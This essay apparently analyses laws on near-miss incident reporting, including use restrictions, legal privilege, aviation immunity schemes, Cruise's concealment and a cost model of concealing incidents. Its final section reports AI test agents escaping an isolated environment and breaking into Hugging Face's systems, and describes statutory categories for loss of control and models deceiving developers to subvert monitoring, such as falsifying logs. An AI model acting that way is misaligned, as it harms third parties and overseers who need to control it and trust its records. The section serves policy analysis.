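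The company can also argue from human rights law. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that prosecutors had denied Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, a fair trial by relying on answers he had been legally obliged to give to government inspectors. The court added that the right not to incriminate oneself does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant. On that view, prosecutors could use the crane's inspection log, but a report that the law forced the owner to write looks more like Saunders's answers.

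The self-incrimination argument probably fails for most safety reports. In *O'Halloran and Francis v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation where the law required two motorists to name the driver after their cars set off speed cameras. The court reasoned that people who choose to keep cars accept certain duties because cars can kill, and that the police had asked for one simple fact. A company that operates tower cranes has accepted similar duties. It would have a better case if the law required it to explain its own failings in detail, which RIDDOR does not quite do.

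The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects a person from having to be a witness against himself, but the Supreme Court decided in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation cannot rely on it. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the court applied this rule to a man who ran two small companies largely by himself. He had to hand over the companies' papers even though they might incriminate him, but the government could not tell the jury that he had handed them over.

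The two countries differ less in practice than in principle. British companies have a privilege that American companies lack, but reporting laws usually remove it. Companies in both countries have to look for protection in the law that requires the report.

### Limits on what aviation authorities may do

European aviation law offers considerable protection, mainly to individuals. Article 15 of *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) forbids national authorities and aviation companies from using information from occurrence reports "in order to attribute blame or liability", or for any purpose other than maintaining or improving aviation safety.

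Article 16 then sets out three protections. Authorities must not bring proceedings over "unpremeditated or inadvertent infringements of the law" that they know about only because somebody reported them under the regulation. In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use a report against the person who made it or anyone it mentions. Employers must not penalise staff on the basis of what a reporter has told them. So a pilot who reports climbing through the wrong altitude should not lose their job or licence because of the report.

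This rule puts the principle of "just culture" into law. The regulation defines a just culture as one in which people are not punished for actions and decisions that fit their training and experience, but gross negligence, deliberate violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Each company must consult staff representatives and adopt its own rules for applying this principle.

None of the three protections applies in cases of wilful misconduct. Nor do they apply where a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a "profound failure of professional responsibility" caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised aviation safety. A near miss can be enough, because the conduct need not have caused damage.

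The earlier law, *Regulation (EC) No 216/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), had simply excluded "cases of gross negligence". The longer wording gives pilots a clearer idea of what would forfeit the protection, and it sets a high threshold for losing it. But two reasonable officials could apply its terms, such as "manifest" and "profound", differently to the same event, and a pilot has to decide whether to report before any official has applied them.

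Criminal law is the largest gap in these protections. The ban on bringing proceedings applies "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law", and the ban on using reports against people covers only disciplinary and administrative proceedings. Countries may choose to extend the second ban to criminal and civil cases. According to the regulation's preamble, passengers and other third parties keep whatever right to sue their national law gives them. The protections also don't stop an authority from doing whatever is necessary for safety, which could include grounding an aircraft because of a report.

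The regulation protects airlines less than it protects their pilots. It defines a "reporter" as a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company, and gives protection from employers to employees and contractors. An airline facing action over its maintenance would have to rely mainly on the general ban in Article 15.

The British version of these rules binds fewer public authorities than the EU's. The EU text forbids "Member States" to bring proceedings, which covers every public authority in the country. The British text, *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, applies this ban only to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). The British version of Article 15 in *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* likewise binds the CAA and aviation companies. On this wording, neither article directly restrains the police or the Crown Prosecution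 Service. The change may matter less than it seems, because the EU text already allowed for national criminal law and the CAA prosecutes aviation offences itself. The government can extend the protection to criminal and civil proceedings.

Article 15 also requires the CAA and the justice authorities to agree in advance how to balance prosecutions against the need to keep safety information coming in. The High Court had to find such a balance under a related law on accident investigations, after a vintage jet crashed at the 2015 Shoreham air show and killed 11 men. In *Chief Constable of Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport* (2016), the court allowed the police to have cockpit film held by the accident investigators, but not what the pilot had told them. The cameras had recorded the flight for reasons unconnected with the investigation, while the pilot had spoken on the understanding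 that he was helping to prevent other accidents. A jury acquitted the pilot of manslaughter in 2019.

### Sending reports to someone other than the regulator

A promise not to use a report is more reliable if the regulator never learns who wrote it. The United States began withholding the writers' identities from its aviation regulator after a fatal crash that closely resembled an earlier near miss. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, because the crew had misunderstood a clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

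The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to receive the reports instead. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone may report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA's analysts remove the names before sharing their findings, and send the reporter a dated slip as proof of filing.

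An FAA regulation bars the agency from using safety reports submitted to NASA, or information derived from them, in enforcement, except for information about accidents and criminal offences, which the reporting programme excludes altogether. NASA passes reports of possible crimes to the Justice Department without removing the reporter's name.

The FAA can still discover a violation in other ways, because radar and radio recordings show a good deal of what pilots do. The pilot can then produce the slip from NASA and ask the FAA to waive the penalty. Shackelford's *FAA updates aviation safety reporting program*, a law firm's account, stresses that the waiver does not affect the finding that the pilot broke the rules. It removes only the sanction, normally a fine or a suspended licence. To get it, the pilot must meet several conditions:

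- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence to hold the licence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot to have committed another violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the event, or of learning about the violation.

Pilots have lost cases over whether their conduct was "inadvertent". In 1979 Captain Lowell Ferguson landed a Western Airlines jet at Buffalo, Wyoming, instead of Sheridan. He hadn't meant to, but a federal appeals court denied him the waiver in *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982). The judges compared someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee with someone who leaves the cup on the edge of a table. Neither wants the coffee on the floor, but the second person made a choice that led to the spill. Similarly, Ferguson had chosen not to make the checks that would have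 identified the airport.

Shackelford describes a later case in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and also hears pilots' appeals, again decided that conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. These decisions narrow the waiver considerably. Many serious near misses begin with someone choosing to skip a check, and those are the ones safety analysts most want to read about. But the waiver matters only when the FAA has found out on its own. Otherwise, a pilot who skipped a check can still report it to NASA without giving the FAA anything to act on.

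### Keeping reports out of court

Other laws let a regulator read a report but stop some parties from using it in court. These laws vary widely in whom they protect and in which proceedings.

One of the oldest protections is an American federal law that bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a "civil action for damages" over something the report mentions. The NTSB applies this to the reports in which it decides the probable cause of an accident, and does not object when lawyers use its investigators' factual reports. The law is meant to stop lawsuits from turning into arguments over the NTSB's conclusions. It does not cover criminal cases, so it does little to reassure an airline that fears prosecution. Britain lacks even this protection. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal allowed a dead passenger's family to use an official air accident report in their claim against the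 pilot.

A similar American law covers the accident reports that railway companies have to file. An injured passenger cannot use the report in a claim for damages, but a government lawyer can use it in a prosecution.

American medical device law restricts the use of hospitals' safety reports in lawsuits, but not manufacturers' reports. A hospital must report when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. No one may use its report in a civil action between private parties unless whoever made the report knew that it contained false information. The same protection covers the hospital's staff and doctors who report voluntarily. A manufacturer must also report, and may state that its report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, but a patient's lawyer can still ask a court to accept the report as evidence. The distinction makes sense if Congress thought that hospitals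 had little to gain from reporting other people's faulty products, and that manufacturers needed to be held responsible for their own.

The widest American protection is in the *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act* of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require companies in sectors such as energy, water and transport to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The act bars these reports from evidence and from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The bar applies before any federal, state or local court, regulator or other authority. It also covers drafts and other material "created for the sole purpose of preparing, drafting, or submitting such report".

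The words "sole purpose" limit the protection. It does not cover an engineer's email about the attack or a log of the attacker's movements, because these were created for other reasons, and the statute expressly preserves the other side's right to obtain them. It also does not cover a memo that a company writes for both CISA and its own board, so a careful company will write a separate memo for each.

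CIRCIA also restricts regulators outside the courtroom. According to PolicyRisk, an online guide to the statute, governments generally may not take enforcement action using information they have only from these reports. The exception is a government body that expressly accepts a report to CISA in place of a report to itself. This restriction comes closer than most laws to dealing with evidence that an investigator would not have found without the report. But if a state regulator also learns of an attack from a newspaper, it no longer has that information only from the report.

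Companies that do not report lose much of this protection. If CISA suspects that a company has hidden an incident, it can ask for information, and the answers get the same protection as a report. If the company doesn't answer adequately, CISA can issue a subpoena. It may then pass what it obtains through the subpoena to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it against the company. This gives companies a sensible incentive to report on time rather than wait for a subpoena.

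For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. CISA proposed the detailed rule for companies in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Once the rule takes effect, companies will have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. They will not have to report every near miss, because the statute excludes events that put a computer system in imminent danger without compromising it.

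Under EU data protection law, companies must report a leak of personal data to the authority, normally within 72 hours, and in serious cases tell the people affected. Germany's *Federal Data Protection Act* allows authorities to use such a notice against the person who made it in criminal or administrative fine proceedings only with that person's consent. The legislature wanted to avoid forcing people to incriminate themselves. The restriction does not apply to customers who sue over the leak.

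The German statute restricts "use", which is broader than "admission in evidence", and lawyers there disagree about how far it reaches. On a broad reading, an authority that learned of a leak only from the notice could not fine the company, even with evidence from its own later inspection. A company with terrible security could then avoid a fine by reporting the leak before the authority learned of it. On a narrow reading, the authority would only have to leave the notice out of the file. Companies would then have little reason to trust the protection, since inspectors could still use the notice to find other evidence.

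### Legal privilege for internal investigations

The protections described so far mostly cover what a company sends to an authority. The company's own investigation report on a near miss will often contain much more. Clare and Elvin note that HSE and local councils commonly ask for a copy and use it as a starting point for identifying breaches. A company that wants to withhold it has to rely on legal privilege.

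Litigation privilege is the most relevant kind. It covers documents a company creates for a legal case that is under way or that it reasonably expects. The House of Lords set the main test in *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1980). A railwayman died in a collision between two locomotives, and within two days the Board prepared a report that included witness statements. His widow sued and asked for the report. The Board refused because one reason for preparing it was to help its solicitors defend such claims.

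The House of Lords ordered the Board to disclose the report. To be privileged, the report had to have been prepared mainly, though not solely, for litigation, and finding out how to run the railway safely had been at least as important. The report stated that it was for the Board's solicitor, but that made no difference. Clare and Elvin warn that a heading such as "legally privileged" will not decide whether a report is privileged today either.

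Under *Waugh*, a report on a crane's collapse is probably not privileged if a safety manager investigates to prevent another collapse, but it may be if the company's lawyers commission the same investigation to prepare for a prosecution. Privilege is harder to claim after a near miss because nobody is injured or likely to sue, so the company may struggle to show that it expected a legal case.

Two decisions in 2018 reached different results. In *R v Jukes*, a worker at a waste recycling company had died in a baling machine. Paul Jukes, the transport and operations manager, signed a statement for the company's solicitors accepting that he was responsible for health and safety, but later told investigators that he was not. The prosecution used the statement against him, and a jury convicted him of failing to take reasonable care for others' safety. He received nine months in prison.

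The Court of Appeal held that the statement was not privileged. When Jukes signed it, the police and HSE were still investigating, and there was no evidence that anyone in the company knew enough to expect a prosecution. Privilege would have given him little protection anyway, because in an internal investigation it normally belongs to the company that hired the lawyers, and the company can waive it without asking its employees.

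Later that year, in *SFO v ENRC*, a different panel of the Court of Appeal took a more generous view. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) wanted interview notes and other documents from an internal investigation into alleged bribery at ENRC, a mining group. The court held that most of them were privileged. It found that ENRC had good reason to expect a prosecution before the SFO formally began to investigate, and that privilege covers work to avoid a prosecution as well as work to defend against one. The court accepted that a reputable company wants to uphold high standards for their own sake, but observed that the threat of criminal law enforces those standards.

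That observation is hard to reconcile with *Waugh*, in which the railway's claim to privilege failed because it also wanted to improve safety. A company could now argue that it investigated a near miss mainly to avoid court proceedings, and that making the site safer was a means to that end. The argument is stronger after a death, when HSE is certain to investigate, than after a crane falls in an empty yard. *Jukes* relied on the High Court's ruling against ENRC, which the Court of Appeal later overturned. The reasoning in *Jukes* is therefore less secure, but another court could still reach the same result on the same facts.

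Privilege protects documents and conversations, not the facts in them. The lawyers' report on the pin may be privileged, but the pin is not, and neither is the maintenance log that the report quotes. A company may choose to disclose a privileged report. Clare and Elvin suggest that this can show cooperation and help persuade a regulator not to prosecute, but add that lawyers may advise against it if the report reveals a possible breach. HSE is therefore more likely to see a privileged report when the contents help the company.

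They also advise companies on wording, in case a regulator obtains the report. Where appropriate, a company might describe new precautions as "enhancements, rather than remedial steps", to avoid implying that the old ones were inadequate. An inspector reading the report would then have to work out whether the company had fixed a fault or improved a system that was already good.

### One near miss under five designs

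Suppose an airline captain taxis past a row of red lights before dawn and onto a runway where another aircraft is about to land. The other pilot sees him, climbs away and passes about 60 metres overhead. The captain reports that he was reading a message on his phone, that he had slept for four hours, and that he had called the airline's rostering office the evening before to say he was too tired to fly. The airline's safety manager interviews the crew and writes in an internal report that the office took five such calls that month and changed nobody's duties.

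A prosecutor is considering charges against the captain and the airline. The prosecutor has the radar data, the control tower's recordings and the duty rosters whichever law applies, and can easily prove that the aircraft was on the runway. The table shows what happens to the two reports under each design.

| Design | Captain's report | Airline's internal report |
|---|---|---|
| No use restriction, as in RIDDOR | Usable against the captain, and against the airline if hearsay rules allow | Usable |
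| Limits on authorities, as in Regulation 376/2014 | Not usable in licence proceedings unless an exception applies; criminal use depends on national law | Authorities may not use information from the captain's report to attribute blame |
| Independent recipient, as with NASA | Not usable by the FAA, unless it concerns an accident or a crime | Usable |
| Bar on evidence, as in CIRCIA | Not usable in any court | Usable, unless the airline wrote it solely to prepare the captain's report |
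| Legal privilege | Usable, because it went to the regulator | Not usable if the airline wrote it mainly for litigation |

The captain's biggest problem under the European and NASA designs is that he used his phone. Under the European rules, an official would have to decide whether reading a message while approaching a runway showed serious disregard of an obvious risk. If it did, the captain would lose his protection even though the aircraft did not collide. Under the American programme, the FAA could use the tower's recording to find a violation, and would probably argue that picking up the phone was a choice, like leaving a coffee cup on the edge of a table. But the FAA might not know about the phone without his report.

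The internal report could harm the airline more than the captain's report, which mentions only one telephone call that the airline might dismiss as a misunderstanding. The internal report shows that the office ignored five calls in a month, which is evidence that managers had been warned about tired pilots and did nothing. A bar like CIRCIA's would not keep that finding out of court if the safety manager was also trying to improve the rosters. Privilege might, but only if the airline asked for the investigation mainly with litigation in mind.

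If both reports are unusable, the prosecutor can still call the rostering clerk as a witness or obtain the airline's telephone records, but someone has to know about the calls first. The radar shows where the aircraft was and the roster shows when the captain was on duty, but neither would lead an investigator to the calls.

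## Whether enforcement makes people stop reporting

Every use restriction takes evidence away from a prosecutor. Lawmakers accept this loss because of what might be called the candour argument, which has three premises. The first is that regulators learn about many near misses only because somebody involved describes them honestly. The second is that people will stop reporting, or will leave out whatever might incriminate them, if the authorities use those descriptions to punish people. The third is that the lost information would have prevented more harm than the punishment does.

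The first premise is true of only some events. A collapsed crane is hard to hide, but if a fitter finds a cracked pin and quietly replaces it, only the fitter may ever know. William Reynard, who ran the NASA programme that receives American pilots' reports, argues in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that accident investigators are good at finding out what happened but less good at finding out why. People who survive a near miss can explain it. More than 70% of the reports to NASA contained an admission of human error, and many of those errors would have left no other trace.

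The other two premises are harder to establish, and the best evidence on them comes from a few countries that changed how they treated pilots and air traffic controllers.

### Denmark's increase in reports

In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why his members were not reporting near misses. Parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001. It generally protects controllers, pilots and others from prosecution and discipline over an event if they report it promptly.

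GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists, published the best-known figures in 2004. Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year of the new system, compared with 15 the year before. The two figures count different things, so they don't show a 65-fold increase. In *Drawing the Line*, a paper on reporting for the Dutch parliament, the psychologist Patrick Hudson cites the Danish service's head of investigations, who explained that before the law controllers had reported only losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Reports of those rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

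A threefold rise is still too large to be due to chance, but any of several changes could have increased reporting. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, the law made reporting compulsory and confidential at the same time as it removed the threat of punishment. The air traffic service also wrote to every controller, held briefings, and set up a department that told people what it had learned from their reports.

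The duty to report may have worked partly by making silence riskier. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety library, when a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only if they report it too. A controller who kept quiet after two aircraft came too close would therefore have had no protection if either pilot reported it.

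Pilots' reports offer a slightly better comparison, because Danish pilots were already reporting operational problems before 2001, without protection. Those reports increased by more than 75% under the new system. The duty to report was new for pilots too, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of protection either. Controllers at the briefings raised concerns about confidentiality and punishment, which is the strongest sign that fear had discouraged reporting.

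### The Schiphol prosecution

The Dutch evidence, by contrast, links prosecution to less reporting. On 10 December 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet was accelerating for take-off in poor visibility at Schiphol airport, near Amsterdam, when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway ahead. They stopped in time. A trainee controller had cleared them for take-off, believing that the 747 had already crossed.

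SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022) reports that investigators from LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, found ambiguous labels on a new control panel, an assistant controller with no radar screen, and a coach who was also supervising the tower. Prosecutors charged the trainee controller, the coach and the assistant with endangering people or property. In August 2001 a court fined the trainee and the coach the equivalent of about $450 each and acquitted the assistant. In September 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no penalty.

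The usual claim is that controllers' reports then fell by half. Julian Moxon, writing in the magazine Flight International, attributed this figure to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, and quoted LVNL's head as saying "We are still suffering because of it". Neither he nor SKYbrary gives the numbers behind it. CANSO's *Safety Evolution Guide*, from the trade association for air traffic control organisations, includes LVNL's count of reported incidents that controllers had caused:

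| Year | Reports | Stage of the case |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | Before the trial |
| 2001 | 36 | First verdict in August |
| 2002 | 26 | Appeal verdict in September |
| 2003 | 27 | After the case |
| 2004 | 45 | Two years before legal protection |

The largest fall, from 45 to 26, is 42%. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap that large between two given years about 3% of the time, but a large gap is more likely when the years are chosen as the highest and lowest of five. The series also begins more than a year after the near miss, so it does not show what was normal before the case. LVNL had meanwhile made 23 safety recommendations, and if these worked, there would have been fewer incidents to report.

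The recovery is hard to reconcile with the candour argument, because reports were back at 45 in 2004 and Dutch law did not protect reporters until 2006. Controllers may have regained confidence because LVNL was campaigning on their behalf, or because prosecutors did not bring another similar case.

The count may also miss a more serious effect on what controllers reported. According to CANSO, they still reported incidents, but only "comfortable" ones, and they cooperated less with investigators. If they left out the worst events or described them vaguely, the regulator lost important safety information in addition to the 19 reports a year.

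LVNL has an interest in the story because it was defending its staff, but it acknowledges that such evidence is rare, calling the case "still one of the only reported cases" of its kind among air traffic organisations (LVNL, 2024). The case also concerns the prosecution of individuals. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024), LVNL was angry because it thought prosecutors should have charged the organisation instead of its employees. A regulator that wants to fine a company over a near miss could reasonably cite LVNL in support.

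Most of the other European evidence is what people in aviation told researchers. EUROCONTROL's *Report on ATM Incident Reporting Culture* (2005) identified fear of prosecution and lack of confidentiality as the two main legal obstacles to reporting. Its task force included air traffic organisations and the controllers' association, which had reasons to want protection. The task force also noted that some countries and organisations were reluctant to share data because they might compare badly with others, a problem that immunity for controllers would not solve.

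Houtman's (2009) master's thesis, *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, drew on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires. Houtman had worked for the Dutch aviation police for about 20 years before moving to LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation. He concluded that tougher use of criminal law had reduced some kinds of reporting. He also found that pilots and controllers often incriminated themselves by speaking freely to the police without first asking for a lawyer. One young pilot told him she would answer every question honestly after a collision, and was appalled to learn that she could be arrested for what she said. People like her are candid because they do not know the law. A prosecution may therefore reduce reporting mainly because others in the profession learn from it what the law already allowed.

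### What American pilots wanted

In the United States, the organisation receiving the reports changed more than the legal protection did. When the FAA, the aviation regulator, began its own reporting scheme in 1975, it promised not to use reports against the people who made them and offered to waive discipline in many cases, but pilots still did not use it. Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that the FAA ran the scheme for about a year "without result". Many in aviation believed that the agency had manipulated or left out data they had given it for an earlier study of near collisions.

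NASA took over from the FAA in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold. NASA was soon receiving more than 5,000 a year, although the designers had expected 2,000. The offer of immunity was broadly the same as before, so the increase is good evidence that pilots cared about who would read their reports. But it must also have helped that pilots' and controllers' organisations, which had mostly opposed the FAA's scheme, agreed to recommend NASA's to their members.

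An earlier American scheme suggests that people report less when a regulator withdraws protection. The FAA collected reports of near collisions between 1968 and 1971. It revoked immunity after about a year, the number of reports fell sharply, and the agency abandoned the scheme. This account comes from aviation groups that were lobbying Congress in 1979 to preserve immunity, and Eisenbraun gives no counts.

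The 1979 dispute provides a better test of whether enforcement discourages reporting. The original waiver protected everyone involved in an incident if any one of them reported it. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, wanted to abolish the waiver but keep reporters anonymous. After protests, he settled for a narrower waiver that covers only the person who files the report and excludes recent offenders. Aviation groups had warned that people would stop reporting, but the number of reports rose from about 3,000 a year in the early days to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). Growth in air traffic cannot explain a tenfold increase, though reports could have fallen temporarily after 1979 without affecting the long-term trend.

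This history led Reynard to think that a reporting system might succeed without a waiver of penalties, but that a ban on using the reports themselves was "essential". On this view, pilots can accept that the FAA may use a radar recording to punish them, as long as it does not use their own reports. If he is right, prosecutors can use independent evidence to pursue a near miss without doing much damage to reporting.

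### Other reasons for silence

Fear of punishment is only one reason people do not report. Hudson lists others, including embarrassment, the awkwardness of reporting a boss or a close colleague, and the belief that nothing will change. He cites a 1990 study of a petrochemical company in which staff's near-miss reports focused on faulty equipment and covered organisational problems less than the company's accident investigations did. The researchers thought that staff reported what they believed managers could fix.

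*Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (2007), by Sue Evans and colleagues, compared ten hospital units in South Australia with ten others that carried on as before. Staff in the first ten received intensive training, easier ways to report and better feedback. Those units then produced significantly more reports than the comparison units, by about 60 for every 10,000 days that patients spent in a ward bed. The researchers did not assign units at random, and they introduced all the changes together, so the results don't show which one worked. But hospitals can evidently get many more reports without a new law on immunity. Denmark introduced training and feedback at the same time as its law, so the law's effect there is hard to separate from theirs.

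A legal duty to report does not ensure that employers report everything either. In 2024/25, employers reported 59,219 non-fatal injuries to employees, whereas HSE estimates that accidents at work injure about 623,000 people a year. Most of that gap is legitimate, because employers need not report minor injuries. But HSE has estimated in the past, by comparing reports with household surveys, that employers report only about half of the non-fatal injuries they should. Some employers probably fear prosecution, since HSE can use what they send. Others may not know the rules or may find the form too much trouble, and HSE is proposing to simplify it. HSE also suspects that companies hide work-related illness to protect their reputation with potential recruits, who would be put off whether or not HSE prosecuted.

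### What protection costs

Even if protection produces more reports, lawmakers need to know whether those reports are worth more than the enforcement given up to get them. Nobody has measured the value of both, so the third premise of the candour argument is supported largely by examples.

One of the best examples comes from Las Vegas. On a moonless night, an air traffic controller gave a pilot a heading and cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. His report to NASA was the second of its kind. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. Fining either of the pilots who reported it for a minor breach would not have reduced the risk of hitting the mountains.

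Bond replied that the FAA already knew about most of the problems in NASA's reports, some of which were nearly a year old and impossible to verify. He also said that the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that immunity blocked another 116. He complained that one airline had handed out blank NASA forms and told its pilots to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

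John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, looked into the blocked cases. In about 28% of them, the FAA had failed to check with NASA in time. In another 40%, he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. That leaves about a third, or fewer than 40 cases over two years, in which immunity was the only obvious obstacle. Losing those cases was a small sacrifice for thousands of reports, though it would seem larger if one of those pilots had later caused a crash.

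The 1979 compromise dealt sensibly with Bond's best point, about repeat offenders. A pilot who makes one honest mistake may have found a hazard that will lead others to make it too, but a pilot who keeps breaking the same rule is a danger whether or not he reports it. A regulator that never learns who is reporting cannot easily tell the two apart.

Hudson argues that punishment achieves little in any case. He sees no sign that fear of prosecution makes pilots and controllers more careful, and thinks their professional standards influence them more. This is plausible for a controller who misreads a radar screen, since nobody decides to do that, but much less plausible for a company that postpones an inspection to save money. A fine can change the company's decision, so the case for protecting a company's reports is weaker than the case for protecting an employee's.

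The public also has a claim to know about dangerous events, especially the people who were nearly hurt. Denmark exempts the reports themselves from its freedom of information law but publishes summaries. LVNL in the Netherlands goes further and has published its most serious incidents since 2014, according to its *Safety Communication*, which adds that prosecutors consult this register to check that LVNL follows up on them. LVNL believes this makes prosecutors more willing to stay out of incidents that caused no damage. It seems possible to tell the public what happened and still protect the people who reported it.

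### Cruise and the cost of concealment

Regulators can also encourage reporting by punishing concealment. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, left out the dragging.

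California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger of its cars and its misrepresentation of safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of filing a false report. The payments total about $2.1 million, which is small for a company of that size. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It withdrew its driverless cars across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

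Cruise could probably have survived the crash, which another driver started, if it hadn't misled its regulators. FirstEnergy paid far more for misleading its regulator about the Davis-Besse reactor than for the leak. Other companies have good reason to notice, but neither case shows that they now report more.

Cruise may not have weighed the odds, either. Lawyers it hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. They found that staff had meant to play a video of the crash rather than describe it, but connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings. A penalty for concealment deters managers less if they do not think they are concealing anything.

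### When concealment pays

A simple calculation shows how protection and penalties interact for a company that does weigh the odds. Suppose reporting a near miss would cost the company £10 million in liability. Concealing it would cost £40 million if the regulator found out and nothing otherwise. The company compares £10 million with £40 million multiplied by the chance of discovery.

| Chance of discovery | Cost of reporting | Penalty if discovered | Expected cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
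|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £10 million | £40 million | £8 million | Conceal |
| 30% | £10 million | £40 million | £12 million | Report |
| 20% | £5 million | £40 million | £8 million | Report |
| 20% | £10 million | £60 million | £12 million | Report |

The company is indifferent between reporting and concealing when the regulator has a 25% chance of finding out. A regulator that wants the report can raise that chance, halve the liability of companies that report, or increase the penalty for concealment.

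These methods have different effects on safety. In the first row, a near miss costs the company £8 million on average, so it would spend up to that much to prevent one. Halving the liability leads the company to report, but it also reduces the cost of a near miss to £5 million, so the company has less reason to prevent one. Raising the penalty to £60 million also leads the company to report, and it still faces the full £10 million. If the chance of discovery is already 30%, halving the liability gains nothing, because the company would have reported anyway.

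On these figures, penalties look better than protection, but they work only when discovery is reasonably likely. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the penalty for concealment must exceed £500 million, or 50 times the liability, for reporting to be cheaper. Few legislatures would impose such a penalty on a company, and fewer still would fine a controller 50 times the ordinary amount for keeping quiet about a mistake that nobody else noticed. Protection makes most sense for events like that, which are unlikely to be discovered, and least sense for events like a crash on a city street with witnesses and cameras.

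Protecting employees who speak up can make concealed near misses more likely to be discovered without reducing the company's liability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower protections for the AI industry and a system for reporting harmful events. If an engineer can safely tell a regulator about a near miss, managers who planned to conceal it have to expect a higher chance of being found out.

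A company can also avoid looking for problems. If nobody inspects a pin, the company can neither report nor conceal a crack in it. A heavy penalty for hiding inspection findings therefore gives a nervous owner a reason to inspect less, unless the regulator requires inspections and checks that they take place.

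## Which AI incidents developers must report

An AI developer has to choose between reporting and concealing an event only if a law makes the event reportable. Fischer and Presta observe in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still largely decide for themselves how, when and what to report. The laws that do require reporting define a serious incident, and most of these definitions cover only events in which someone was harmed.

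In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that can take actions by itself, such as running programs or using websites. The break-in harmed Hugging Face but injured nobody, so it is a useful test of each definition.

### California's four categories

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). The text, which an online archive of AI laws reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

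- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

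The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of the ways the act specifies, such as by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or by evading its developer's control.

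Only the deception category covers events that cause no harm. If a model falsified its activity logs to hide its actions, the developer might have to report it even if an engineer noticed in time and nothing else happened. The act excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a developer need not report that a model failed such an honesty test.

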